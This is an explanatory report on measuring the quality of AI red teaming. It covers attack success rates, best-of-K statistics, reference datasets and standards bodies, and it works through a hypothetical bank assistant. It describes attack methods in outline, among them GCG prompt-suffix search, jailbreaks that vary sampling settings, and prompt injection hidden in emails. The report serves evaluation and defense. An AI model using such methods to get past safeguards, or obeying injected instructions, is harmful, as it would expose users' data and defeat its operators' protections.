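# Measuring the quality of AI red teaming: metrics, reference datasets and the role of standards bodies

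## What AI red teaming is and what measuring its quality means

AI red teaming is adversarial testing in which people, or programs working for them, try to make an AI system behave in ways its owner does not want, so that the owner learns of failures before a fraudster or customer finds them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...", often with the developers' cooperation. The same wording appeared in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found the order's definition strikingly vague. It left open which failures testers should look for, who should take part and with what resources, and how to document the results.

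### Where the practice came from

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran simulations for the American government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red teaming to the work of the devil's advocate, the church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. In each case someone inside the organisation takes the opponent's part, because the people who made a plan are badly placed to see its flaws.

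Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. By the time *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed such exercises for AI, they were common in military and security work. Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). At first the team looked mainly for conventional security holes and for ways to fool older machine-learning models.

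ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought the term to a much wider public. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red teaming exercise, in which attendees attacked language models by typing prompts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has questioned whether this counts as red teaming. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* reports that some experts consider attacking a model through prompts alone closer to stress testing software than to red teaming in the older security sense.

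### How it differs from penetration testing and from a benchmark

In a penetration test, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors work under specific constraints and try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. The constraints affect the result. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, which reproduces an item from NIST's catalogue of security controls, lists time, resources and skills among them, and refers to a system's resistance to attack within those limits. A security red team has a wider scope, imitating a particular adversary against a whole organisation and showing, in the words of NIST's *red team* entry, "what works for the defenders".

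AI red teaming borrows from both but has to count different things as failures. A penetration tester usually looks for access that an outsider should not have. An AI red team may look for that too, but also for a false promise, an insult or dangerous advice, where reasonable people can disagree about whether the system failed. An AI model may also refuse a prompt and then comply with the same prompt a minute later. A tester can repeat an attempt many times and report how often it works, which Bullwinkel and colleagues give as one reason for testing at scale. SC Media, a security trade publication, therefore goes too far when it concludes from this variability that standard methods cannot produce reproducible attacks.

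A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that every system receives in the same form, which makes comparison easy. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. Red teamers can discover new kinds and fit their testing to one application, but this takes much more human work. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that red teaming can simulate real use and so check whether existing protections hold up. But testers who improvise do not give any two systems the same test. This mattered less when red teams mostly described weaknesses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teams increasingly report rates, which people use to rank systems much as they would use benchmark scores.

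### One exercise from start to finish

A hypothetical bank plans to let an AI assistant answer customers' questions and make small changes to their accounts. It hires a vendor to attack the assistant before launch.

The two sides begin with scope. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how security teams write it into rules of engagement, along with the legal terms and the limits on what testers may do. The main item in the scope is the target system, which is the model or application under test with its settings, filters and tools. The settings include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for people planning an exercise also includes which version is under test and which safeguards are already in place. If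 the bank hands over the model without its filters and its connection to the account database, the vendor will be testing a system that no customer uses.

The next element is the threat model, a statement of who attacks, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For the bank, the attacker might be a fraudster with an ordinary customer login, a few free evenings and no inside knowledge. A dishonest employee who can read the system prompt would need a different threat model and, in effect, a different exercise. Bullwinkel and colleagues also include people with no bad intent, such as a distressed user who gets a bad answer from a chatbot. They advise red teams to start from possible real-world harms and work backwards to how they could be caused.

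The vendor derives its attack goals from the threat model. An attack goal is one unwanted behaviour that testers try to produce, such as the assistant revealing another customer's balance or promising an interest rate that the bank does not offer. Testers often write the goal down as a base prompt, a plain request for the behaviour, which they can reword or disguise. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the base prompts as representing a wider population of requests that fall under the threat model. A vendor that writes 200 goals is therefore claiming, usually without saying so, that they represent the many others it could have written.

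An attempt is one try at one goal. It can be a single message or a long conversation, and the vendor should state which it means. Some testers work by hand; others use software, or set one AI model to attack another. An adaptive attack is one that testers develop against the particular system being tested, changing their approach as they see how it responds. Microsoft's team relies heavily on PyRIT, its own open-source tool, to generate and run attempts in bulk, but people still choose priorities and recognise unfamiliar harms.

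A judge then decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple rule (such as checking whether the reply contains an account number) or another AI model. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the success criteria that the tester cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply broke company policy. The judge only approximates that ruling, often poorly. In Microsoft's experience, AI judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields like medicine, where the team has turned to human experts. The vendor uses the verdicts to calculate an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge counted as successful. These shares are different quantities, so a report must state which one it gives.

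The vendor then writes its report, which has no agreed format. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, on systems including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that organisers had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour for only half of them. Organisers usually disclosed their spending on crowdworkers but not on expert teams, so an outsider could seldom tell how much work went into the findings.

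Fixing the problems a red team finds is normally the owner's job. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to deal with them. Some repairs are routine. When the red team found an outdated component in a video-processing service, the service's developers updated it and cut it off from the network. Faults in the model itself can be much harder to fix. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known ones have no known fix, so the owner has to build layers of protection around the model to make attacks harder. A repair at one company may also leave other companies' models unprotected. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

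After repairing a problem, the vendor attacks the system again. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each problem and verify that the fix has not created new ones. They argue that red teaming without this follow-up is merely a performance. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Even a successful retest does not stay valid for long, because a new model version, a changed filter or a different group of testers can change the outcome. CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024, describes red teaming results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

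### The system, the exercise and the repairs

The attack success rate in the bank's report depends both on how robust the assistant is, meaning how well it withstands the attackers in the threat model, and on how well the vendor did its work. A rate measured before the repairs cannot show whether the bank fixed anything afterwards.

If the vendor reports a rate of 1%, the assistant may be strong. But the rate could also be low because the testers lacked skill or time, the assistant was never likely to fail at the chosen goals, or the judge missed successes. High rates are also ambiguous, since a lenient judge can count harmless replies as breaches. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers use attack success rates to claim both that one system is safer than another and that one attack method is better than another. A single rate cannot support the first claim without information about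 the attackers' strength, or the second without information about the target system.

If a tester gets the bank's assistant to reveal a stranger's balance and someone confirms the leak, the weakness exists, even if the rest of the exercise was poorly done. A report that finds no weaknesses is weaker evidence because, according to CSET, red teaming can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. How far the bank can trust a low rate of successful attacks depends on the quality of the exercise, which the bank has to establish by other means.

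Those means include a record of how hard the testers tried and some account of coverage, the share of relevant weaknesses, risks or system parts that they examined. They also include evidence of validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it claims to measure. For exercises that test a model's protective filters and training, CSET suggests attacking an unguarded version as well. If testers cannot make even that version misbehave, their failure against the guarded one shows very little. CSET also wants people to be able to compare how well different systems were red teamed. This is hard at present, partly because companies disagree about what red teaming is for.

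Repairs depend more on the owner than on the testers. The owner may ignore the report from an excellent exercise, or promptly fix a fault that a crude one found. An open finding does not always count against the owner, and Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies. To judge the repairs, the bank's board would need the list of findings, the decision taken on each, and the retest results.

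### Two vendors and one bank assistant

Suppose the bank hires two vendors instead of one. Both test the same version of the assistant, with the same settings, filters and tools. Vendor A writes 1,000 attack goals and makes one attempt at each. It succeeds on 10 and reports an attack success rate of 1%. Vendor B writes 200 goals and makes up to 50 attempts at each. It succeeds on 79 and reports 39.5%.

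Both vendors calculated their percentages correctly and can show how. The bank's security manager has to decide whether the assistant is fit to launch and which vendor to hire next year, but she cannot decide either from the two percentages alone.

### What standards bodies do

One solution would be for both vendors to follow the same written rules. Standards bodies exist to produce such rules. They bring together companies, public authorities, researchers and other interested parties, seek agreement on how to do or measure something, and publish the result. CSET thought that a reputable body such as NIST should publish a list of best practices for AI testing, or at least keep serving as a place where people can work towards consensus.

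The documents this work produces differ in authority, though bodies do not all use the same names for them. A guideline gives advice, which a vendor can follow in part. A technical specification sets detailed requirements, and bodies often use one when the technology is still changing or agreement is not yet broad enough for a full standard. A standard has passed the body's formal consensus and approval process. Following it is usually voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it.

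A certificate is a certifier's statement that a particular product, organisation or person meets the requirements of a named document. The certifier is normally independent of the party it examines and bases the statement on conformity assessment, which means checking by test or audit. How much the bank could learn from a vendor's certificate would depend on the document's requirements. If they covered only the steps of an exercise, Vendor A and Vendor B could both hold the certificate and still report 1% and 39.5%.

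## Why companies have no shared measure

The bank's two vendors could have agreed on a way of counting before they started, but nobody asked them to. Real companies have further reasons for not sharing a measure. They test different systems for different purposes and keep most results private, and testers seldom gain by finding more faults.

### Different purposes, systems and harms

A company that sells a chatbot may red team it to prevent false answers or to comply with rules on banned content. It can tolerate some failures and wants to know how often they happen. CSET points out that organisations concerned with national security care mostly about harm to society, such as help with building a biological weapon. They may need only one reliable route to a weapon to judge the system unsafe, and an average over hundreds of attack goals could hide that route.

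Even one product can need several kinds of test. CSET's review of 23 red teaming tools and related resources gives the example of an office assistant that an attacker tricks into emailing confidential information. A tool built to find that weakness will not fully capture the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning user. Forrester, a technology research firm, likewise advises buyers in *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* that a chatbot, a help desk tool and a drug discovery engine have different risks. Most testing is also in English, Majumdar and colleagues note, which limits its value to a firm whose customers write in Korean.

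Testers also tend to measure in the ways they learned in their own training. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red teaming datasets. Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and they stressed attack success rate, coverage and the diversity of the attacks. The other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content. They started from examples already labelled as harmful or harmless and used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items that a detector catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, so the study is better evidence of where ideas about measurement come from than of what companies do.

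Much smaller choices can also change the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways the instructions to testers varied, including length, the use of examples and whether they defined harm. For an experiment, they then rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

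The attacker, the attack method and the judge stayed the same, yet success rates varied with the wording of the instructions. Instructions that named a risk very broadly or very precisely led to more successes than those in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions. All the attackers in this experiment were AI models, so human testers may respond differently. But automated testing is common, and two vendors using the same software on the same assistant could report different rates simply because they gave the software different instructions.

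### Six exercises compared in 2024

A 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues found that early red-teaming exercises had little in common. It compared tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with the DEF CON event. Three kinds of team carried out these six exercises, under very different conditions. The researchers found the cases through published reports and news stories, so the six do not represent the whole industry.

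| Team | Access to the model | Time and resources | Risks examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Usually the same interface that outside software uses; sometimes a version without safeguards | Few limits; two exercises mentioned 6–7 months of testing | Varied with the experts chosen, in more depth |
| Crowdworkers or event attendees | The outside interface only | About 30–50 minutes per task | Mostly those that were easy to trigger |
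| Language models | Usually full access to the model's internal parameters | Limited by computing power and the number of prompts | Limited by existing data on offensive replies |

Some organisers ran a single round, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Most set broad goals, such as finding any "harmful" behaviour, hoping that testers would explore widely. But testers who were short of time sometimes kept returning to a kind of harm they already knew how to produce.

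Publication was just as uneven. One organiser released all 38,961 of its attacks, but others withheld findings as "too sensitive", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). All six exercises found problems, but no developer decided against releasing its model. Details of the repairs were often missing, so outsiders could not tell whether the problems had been fixed.

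Companies have since published more about their methods. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes a practice that began with the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and notes that several other laboratories have published their methods. Automation has become prominent, at least in research, with 190 of the 228 items in the 2026 review using it. But the review also found that some teams publish their full instructions, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

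Practitioners seem to be moving towards agreement on what a report should contain. Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 of them for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster at DEF CON 34, and found that reporting was still inconsistent. The interviewees agreed on four essentials, none of which was a common score: the threat model, details of the method, the harms found, and information that helps someone fix them.

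### The CSET workshop

In December 2024, CSET brought together people from universities, government and business to discuss AI testing. The participants acknowledged that red teaming had no established best practices. Speakers at a Carnegie Mellon workshop had called for such practices ten months earlier. CSET's account, which adds its own recommendations, describes four challenges: measurement, scoping, transparency and incentives.

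Words such as "safe" and "capable" have no agreed meaning that a tester could measure. When a company says it will red team a model for safety, people often take this as a promise that the model will be safe. Each company also chooses testers and scenarios based on its own predictions about the model's effects, and another company may predict differently.

CSET suggests a more exact measure, edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Testers could use it to compare the prompts that get past the safeguards on two versions of a model. This might help one developer track its own progress, but edit distance is a doubtful measure of difficulty, because an attacker may need days to find a three-word change.

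Scoping is hard because most exercises test a model by itself. Whether a model helps someone break into a company's network depends partly on the network, which such a test leaves out. CSET recommends testing whole applications where possible, and supplementing red teaming with releases to small groups of users. Both would make results more realistic but harder to compare between companies, since each company would be testing a different combination of model, data and connected services.

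### Confidentiality

Companies have understandable reasons for secrecy. Their test records may contain proprietary data, and a description of how they look for weaknesses could help an attacker. In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) acknowledged this risk but noted that publishing results also lets others learn from them and hold companies to account. She proposed that companies send results and repair logs to a central body, which could compare models without making everything public.

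Security concerns do not explain all the gaps. None of the six organisers published the full cost of an exercise. Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that publishing it carries relatively little risk, and that without such figures outside organisations cannot tell whether they could afford to run an exercise. Sinha and colleagues point to coordinated disclosure, a formal process in cybersecurity that offers a precedent for temporary secrecy. The finder of a fault normally gives the owner time to repair it before publishing the details.

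Secrecy also limits research. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 industry practitioners to an interview, and three accepted. Of the other 60 people they approached, 19 accepted. People decline interviews for many reasons, but the researchers also note that industry red teaming often happens in confidential settings. A company that wants to measure quality the way its competitors do may be unable to find out how they do it.

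### Who gains from a harder test

A vendor may have a commercial reason to prefer its own score. If every vendor reported the same measure, customers could compare them on price and switch more easily. A private score makes that difficult, especially when prices range from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for a full-system assessment, as Forrester estimated in 2025. This argument is based on how markets usually work, and there is no direct evidence about red teaming vendors.

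The evidence of pressure on the testers themselves is better. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming, at technology companies, outside testing firms and universities. Eleven described testing that began after the software had been built, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a late launch. One contractor said his boss was hinting by the fifth day of a test that they should let the "blue team", the defenders, win. Another said his team had broken into the system behind a weather forecasting product and found a flaw that the defenders could not repair. Managers were at first amused by the team's fake disaster reports, but then ordered the attacks to stop.

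The testers often had little standing to resist this pressure. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators would probably target the worst offender and being the safest would spoil the customer's experience. These accounts show how a company could adopt a good measure and then discourage its staff from testing hard enough to get a bad result. They come from a small group in one country, so they are not evidence of how common such pressure is.

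Outside pressure could change this. CSET discusses making developers liable for harm their models cause, which should give them a reason to test more thoroughly. But harm from an AI system's output is hard to quantify, and a liable company might still keep its test results private. CSET also thinks some developers will improve their testing anyway because they want reliable products. Forrester says customers ask for safety reports. This helps only if customers can recognise a good report. Otherwise, they may favour the vendor that finds the fewest problems.

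### What surveys of companies show

There appears to be no independent survey of a broad sample of companies on whether they red team their AI systems, what they record and how they decide when to stop. Most of the available percentages come from firms with a commercial interest.

THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that only 6% of education organisations have carried out AI red teaming. The figure comes from a survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries by Kiteworks, a data security company. If the industries were equally represented, about 22 respondents worked in education, and the 6% would be one or two people. Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* covers a larger survey by the testing company Applause, with more than 4,400 respondents. It puts a third of organisations in a category of "rigorous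 testing practices like red teaming", which could include companies that do some other kind of testing instead.

SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners in 2026 and reported that 61% use AI in red team work. This figure covers the use of AI to help attack computer systems of any kind, so it doesn't measure how many companies test their AI.

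The interview studies show some of the ways testers decide they have finished, but not how many companies use each one. Some of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked through lists of forbidden words, one of which had four to five thousand entries. An engineer testing a virtual fitting room said it had to meet the standards for release on Apple's App Store. In the exercises and methods that Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed, testing could end after half an hour, two weeks or a fixed number of queries, or when an automated search stopped improving. A finding of "no further weaknesses" would mean something different in each case.

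### What two incompatible reports cost the bank

If the bank's security manager relies on Vendor A's 1% and the test was weak, fraudsters may find what the vendor missed. If she relies on Vendor B's 39.5%, she may delay the launch and pay for repairs that make little difference to customers. A third test would cost more and might match neither result.

She would do better to ask both vendors for their attack goals, instructions and full records of the attempts, so that an expert can work out why the figures differ. This takes the expert's time, and the vendors may refuse if the contract did not require them to share the material. The manager responsible for launching the assistant also has a strong incentive to prefer Vendor A. If the bank hires A again next year because its report caused less trouble, Vendor B will learn that extra effort loses customers.

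### The case against a score

Some practitioners would say the bank asked for the wrong thing, because red teaming exists to find faults that nobody expected and a score distracts from this. The idea is older than AI chatbots. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security writers who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who feel audited may share less about their weaknesses.

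The six early exercises lend this view some support, since each revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Scoring could make such discoveries rarer. If a vendor's reputation depended on its number of successful attacks, its testers would have good reason to repeat easy ones, as hurried testers already did. Lists have a similar effect. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees, who monitored comments that an AI system wrote on social media, said his team discussed only its assigned keywords and had no broader goal. Someone also has to decide what belongs on the list. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events, asks whose interests red teaming protects and who gets to define problematic behaviour. A fixed score settles those questions in advance, possibly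 without consulting the people most affected.

This is a strong argument for leaving exploratory work unscored. A development team that wants to find and fix faults in a new assistant can use a vivid example of a leaked balance without knowing how often the leak would occur. Some measurement still helps, as many people who see red teaming as exploration already accept. The interviewees who described it as a search wanted to know how much of the space they had covered, because a team without that record may repeat work it has already done.

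The argument that red teaming is really about discovery does not apply when a company publishes a success rate, claims that its new model is safer than the old one, or tells a regulator that a repair has worked, because each of these is a claim about quantity. It also does not help a buyer choose between vendors. The bank could reasonably pay for both kinds of work, with one team exploring freely and another testing agreed goals under fixed conditions, as long as nobody presents the first team's count of successes as a measurement of the assistant.

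## Deciding what an attack success rate stands for

Vendor A's 1% attack success rate describes the 1,000 attempts it made on the bank's assistant. The security manager cares about the attempts fraudsters will make after launch. To learn anything about those, she has to treat the 1% as an estimate, much as a pollster treats the answers of 1,000 voters. Neither vendor has told her what its figure is meant to estimate.

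### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues take their answer from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. In their framework, an attack success rate estimates a probability. Which probability it estimates depends on choices the testers make, including the success criteria, the wider distribution of attack goals that the test goals represent, and the attack conditions in the threat model. The testers also need a rule for turning several attempts at one goal into a single verdict, and much of the confusion in published results comes from this rule.

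The bank might decide that an attempt succeeds if the assistant reveals any figure from a stranger's account. The goals could represent requests that a fraudster would plausibly make, each attempted with an ordinary login and one message. The rate then estimates the chance that a randomly chosen request of this kind gets the assistant to reveal such a figure. If the vendor allows ten messages instead of one, it is estimating a different chance, even for the same assistant.

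Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the underlying quantities would be good evidence for the claim being made. They give the analogy of a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. These rates don't show that the new drug is better if the researchers followed its patients for two years and the others for three, and recruiting more patients would not fix the problem.

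Measurement validity means that each attack success rate accurately estimates the quantity it is meant to estimate. A rate can lack validity because complying with the test prompts would do no real harm, as researchers found with many prompts in a public set of 160. It can also lack validity because the judge makes more mistakes on one system's replies than on another's.

Using the same procedure twice does not guarantee that either requirement is met. If a developer has trained its new model on the test prompts, the test no longer measures what it measured on the old model. Different procedures can also be appropriate. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but separate material in English and French.

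The distribution of goals is probably the hardest choice, because nobody knows what fraudsters will ask a product that is not yet on sale. This uncertainty affects comparisons between risks the most. If the assistant fails on more privacy goals than false-promise goals, the vendor may have written privacy goals that were easier to achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing results from a novice's exam in one subject with those from a graduate's exam in another. Goals taken from real conversations would support the comparison, because the difference would then reflect how often each failure happens in use.

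### One reply against 392

The researchers' main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of attacking Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The model is old, so the figures do not measure how easily today's systems fail, but the mistake in method is still easy to make.

One attack, GCG, searches for text to add to a prompt. Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of this search for each prompt, took one reply to the final version, and reported a success rate of 0.31. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. They collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per prompt. A scoring model selected the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. They reported a success rate of 0.89 and concluded that their method was more effective.

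The 0.31 is an estimate of how often a single reply succeeds, while the 0.89 is roughly an estimate of how often at least one of 392 replies does. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. GCG also had hundreds of tries, in its 500 search steps, but the judge assessed only one of the resulting replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have judged replies to 392 of the 500 intermediate versions, though Generation Exploitation might still have won.

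They then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They collected 49 replies to each of the same 100 prompts under every setting. On the 13B model, the share of single replies that succeeded stayed around 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many prompts less likely to work, but others that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, which was enough to produce a success within 49 tries.

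Another experiment used the public set of 160 prompts from a study that compared 17 jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to drop its safeguards). The researchers sent each prompt unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. The share of prompts with at least one successful reply was 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

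That comparison is only approximate, because the two studies used different judges and the harmless prompts inflate the result. On the 7B model, higher temperatures also raised the success rate of single replies, so repetition does not explain everything. A vendor that reports success over 50 attempts should also report the success rate from repeating the plain request 50 times. Otherwise the bank may pay for sophisticated attacks that add very little beyond repetition.

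### The bank's two percentages

Vendor A reported a one-try rate, the success rate when each goal gets one attempt. Vendor B reported a best-of-K rate with K = 50, the share of goals on which at least one of 50 attempts succeeds.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

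1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1% and K at 50, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. On 200 goals that makes 79 successes, which is what Vendor B found. The two vendors may have measured the same assistant equally well, so the gap between their percentages is not evidence that B is more skilled or that A missed anything.

This calculation is valid only if every goal has the same p and every attempt is independent of those before it. The vendors' goals must also represent the same population, and their judges must apply the same criteria. The attempts are not independent if B's testers learn from each refusal, as an adaptive attack requires.

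The match is also exact only because the example is invented. Ten successes in 1,000 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which the formula converts to a best-of-50 rate between 24% and 60%.

### Why the spread between goals matters

Goals almost never share a p. An assistant might firmly refuse most requests but be vulnerable to a few. All four assistants in this table have a one-try attack success rate of 1%, and attempts are independent.

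| How success varies between goals | One-try rate | Best-of-50 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 39.5% |
| 10% of goals succeed 10% of the time; the rest never do | 1% | 9.9% |
| 2% of goals succeed half the time; the rest never do | 1% | about 2% |
| 1% of goals always succeed; the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

The top and bottom rows show the limits. If attempts are independent, a one-try rate of 1% is compatible with any best-of-50 rate from 1% to 39.5%. Likewise, Vendor B's best-of-50 rate of 39.5% is compatible with any one-try rate from 1% to 39.5%.

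Vendor B's records would narrow this down. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, about 44 of the 79 successes should have come in the first 25 attempts at each goal and about 35 in the next 25. If most came in the first few attempts, the assistant has some very weak spots, and its one-try rate is well above 1%.

Results from current systems show how inaccurate the equal-chance formula can be. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as an email. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. With the model's extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding tasks and 0.54% in tasks where the model operated a computer.

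The formula would predict at least one success in about two-thirds of the scenarios in both settings, but the attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only one of 14 computer-use scenarios. That leaves the coding team with 13 scenarios to investigate and the owner of the computer-use product with one. Differences between scenarios may not explain the whole gap between the predicted and observed results, because the attempts may not have been independent.

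The two counts can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of coding attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes may be noise, but a developer that published only one count could still present the safeguard as a small improvement or a small setback.

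The error usually grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred.

### Estimating a best-of-K rate from records

A vendor that has made many attempts at each goal can work out the rate for a smaller number without more testing. If n attempts at a goal produced c successes, the chance that K of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is:

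1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in 50 attempts, the best-of-10 chance is 20%. The vendor averages these chances over all goals. If it stopped at the first success, as Vendor B may have done, it can count the goals that succeeded by the tenth attempt.

Predicting success over more attempts than were made is riskier. A goal that failed in all 100 attempts may still succeed once in 500, so a calculation that treats its chance as zero will come out too low. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by fitting a curve, the beta distribution, to the success chances across goals. They used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the best-of-1,000 rate for 159 prompts, three attack methods, two models and two judges. Their predictions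 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a calculation from the raw success shares.

Hard goals have the same influence in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), which finds that failure on any one goal falls exponentially with repeated attempts, but average failure across goals usually falls more slowly because some goals have very small chances of success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against fitting a straight line to the observed rates, because they are not independent of one another. The curve that Feng and colleagues fit describes one combination of attacker, target system, judge and set of goals. It also assumes independent attempts, so it poorly predicts the results of a human team that changes tactics halfway through.

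### Choosing the rate that suits the decision

A one-try rate suits harm that adds up with use. If 3,000 customers a month ask about interest rates and 1% of the answers contain a false promise, the bank should expect about 30 false promises a month. It can then estimate the cost of honouring them. The test questions have to resemble what customers ask, because a 1% rate on hostile prompts is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary conversations.

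A best-of-K rate suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success. The threat model should determine K. If the bank locks an account after five refused requests, a fraudster would need ten accounts to make the 50 attempts that a best-of-50 rate assumes. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt test deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the system's details and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

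When K is very large, most systems approach a 100% attack success rate, which makes them hard to compare. Small judging errors also accumulate. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes could produce a best-of-50 rate of 39.5% against an assistant that never fails.

When nobody knows how persistent attackers will be, the vendor should report the success rate at several values of K, because the ranking of attack methods can change as K increases. Feng and colleagues tested a method that randomly alters letters against one that uses a specially trained model to write attacks. On GPT-4.1-mini, the random method had the lower success rate after one attempt but the higher rate after 15. Yet when VentureBeat compared safety documents that four developers had published by spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how success grew with repeated attempts.

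Rates with different values of K can occasionally support a comparison. Anthropic reports that, on an outside benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, while a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. More attempts cannot lower a best-of-K rate, so the mismatch puts Opus 5 at a disadvantage, yet its rate on these attacks is still lower. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the mismatch favoured the method they were promoting.

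### Putting an interval around the rate

A rate also needs an interval, a range of true values that are plausible given the data. Repeated attempts at the same goal make the interval harder to calculate, because they give the vendor less information than attempts at new goals would.

Suppose a vendor makes 50 attempts at each of 200 goals, and 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. If the vendor treats the attempts as independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 1% success rate is 0.8% to 1.2%. But if all the successes came from four goals that each succeeded in half their attempts, a different sample of 200 goals might easily have contained two such goals, or seven. Calculating the interval from the 200 goal averages gives about 0% to 2%, which is five times as wide.

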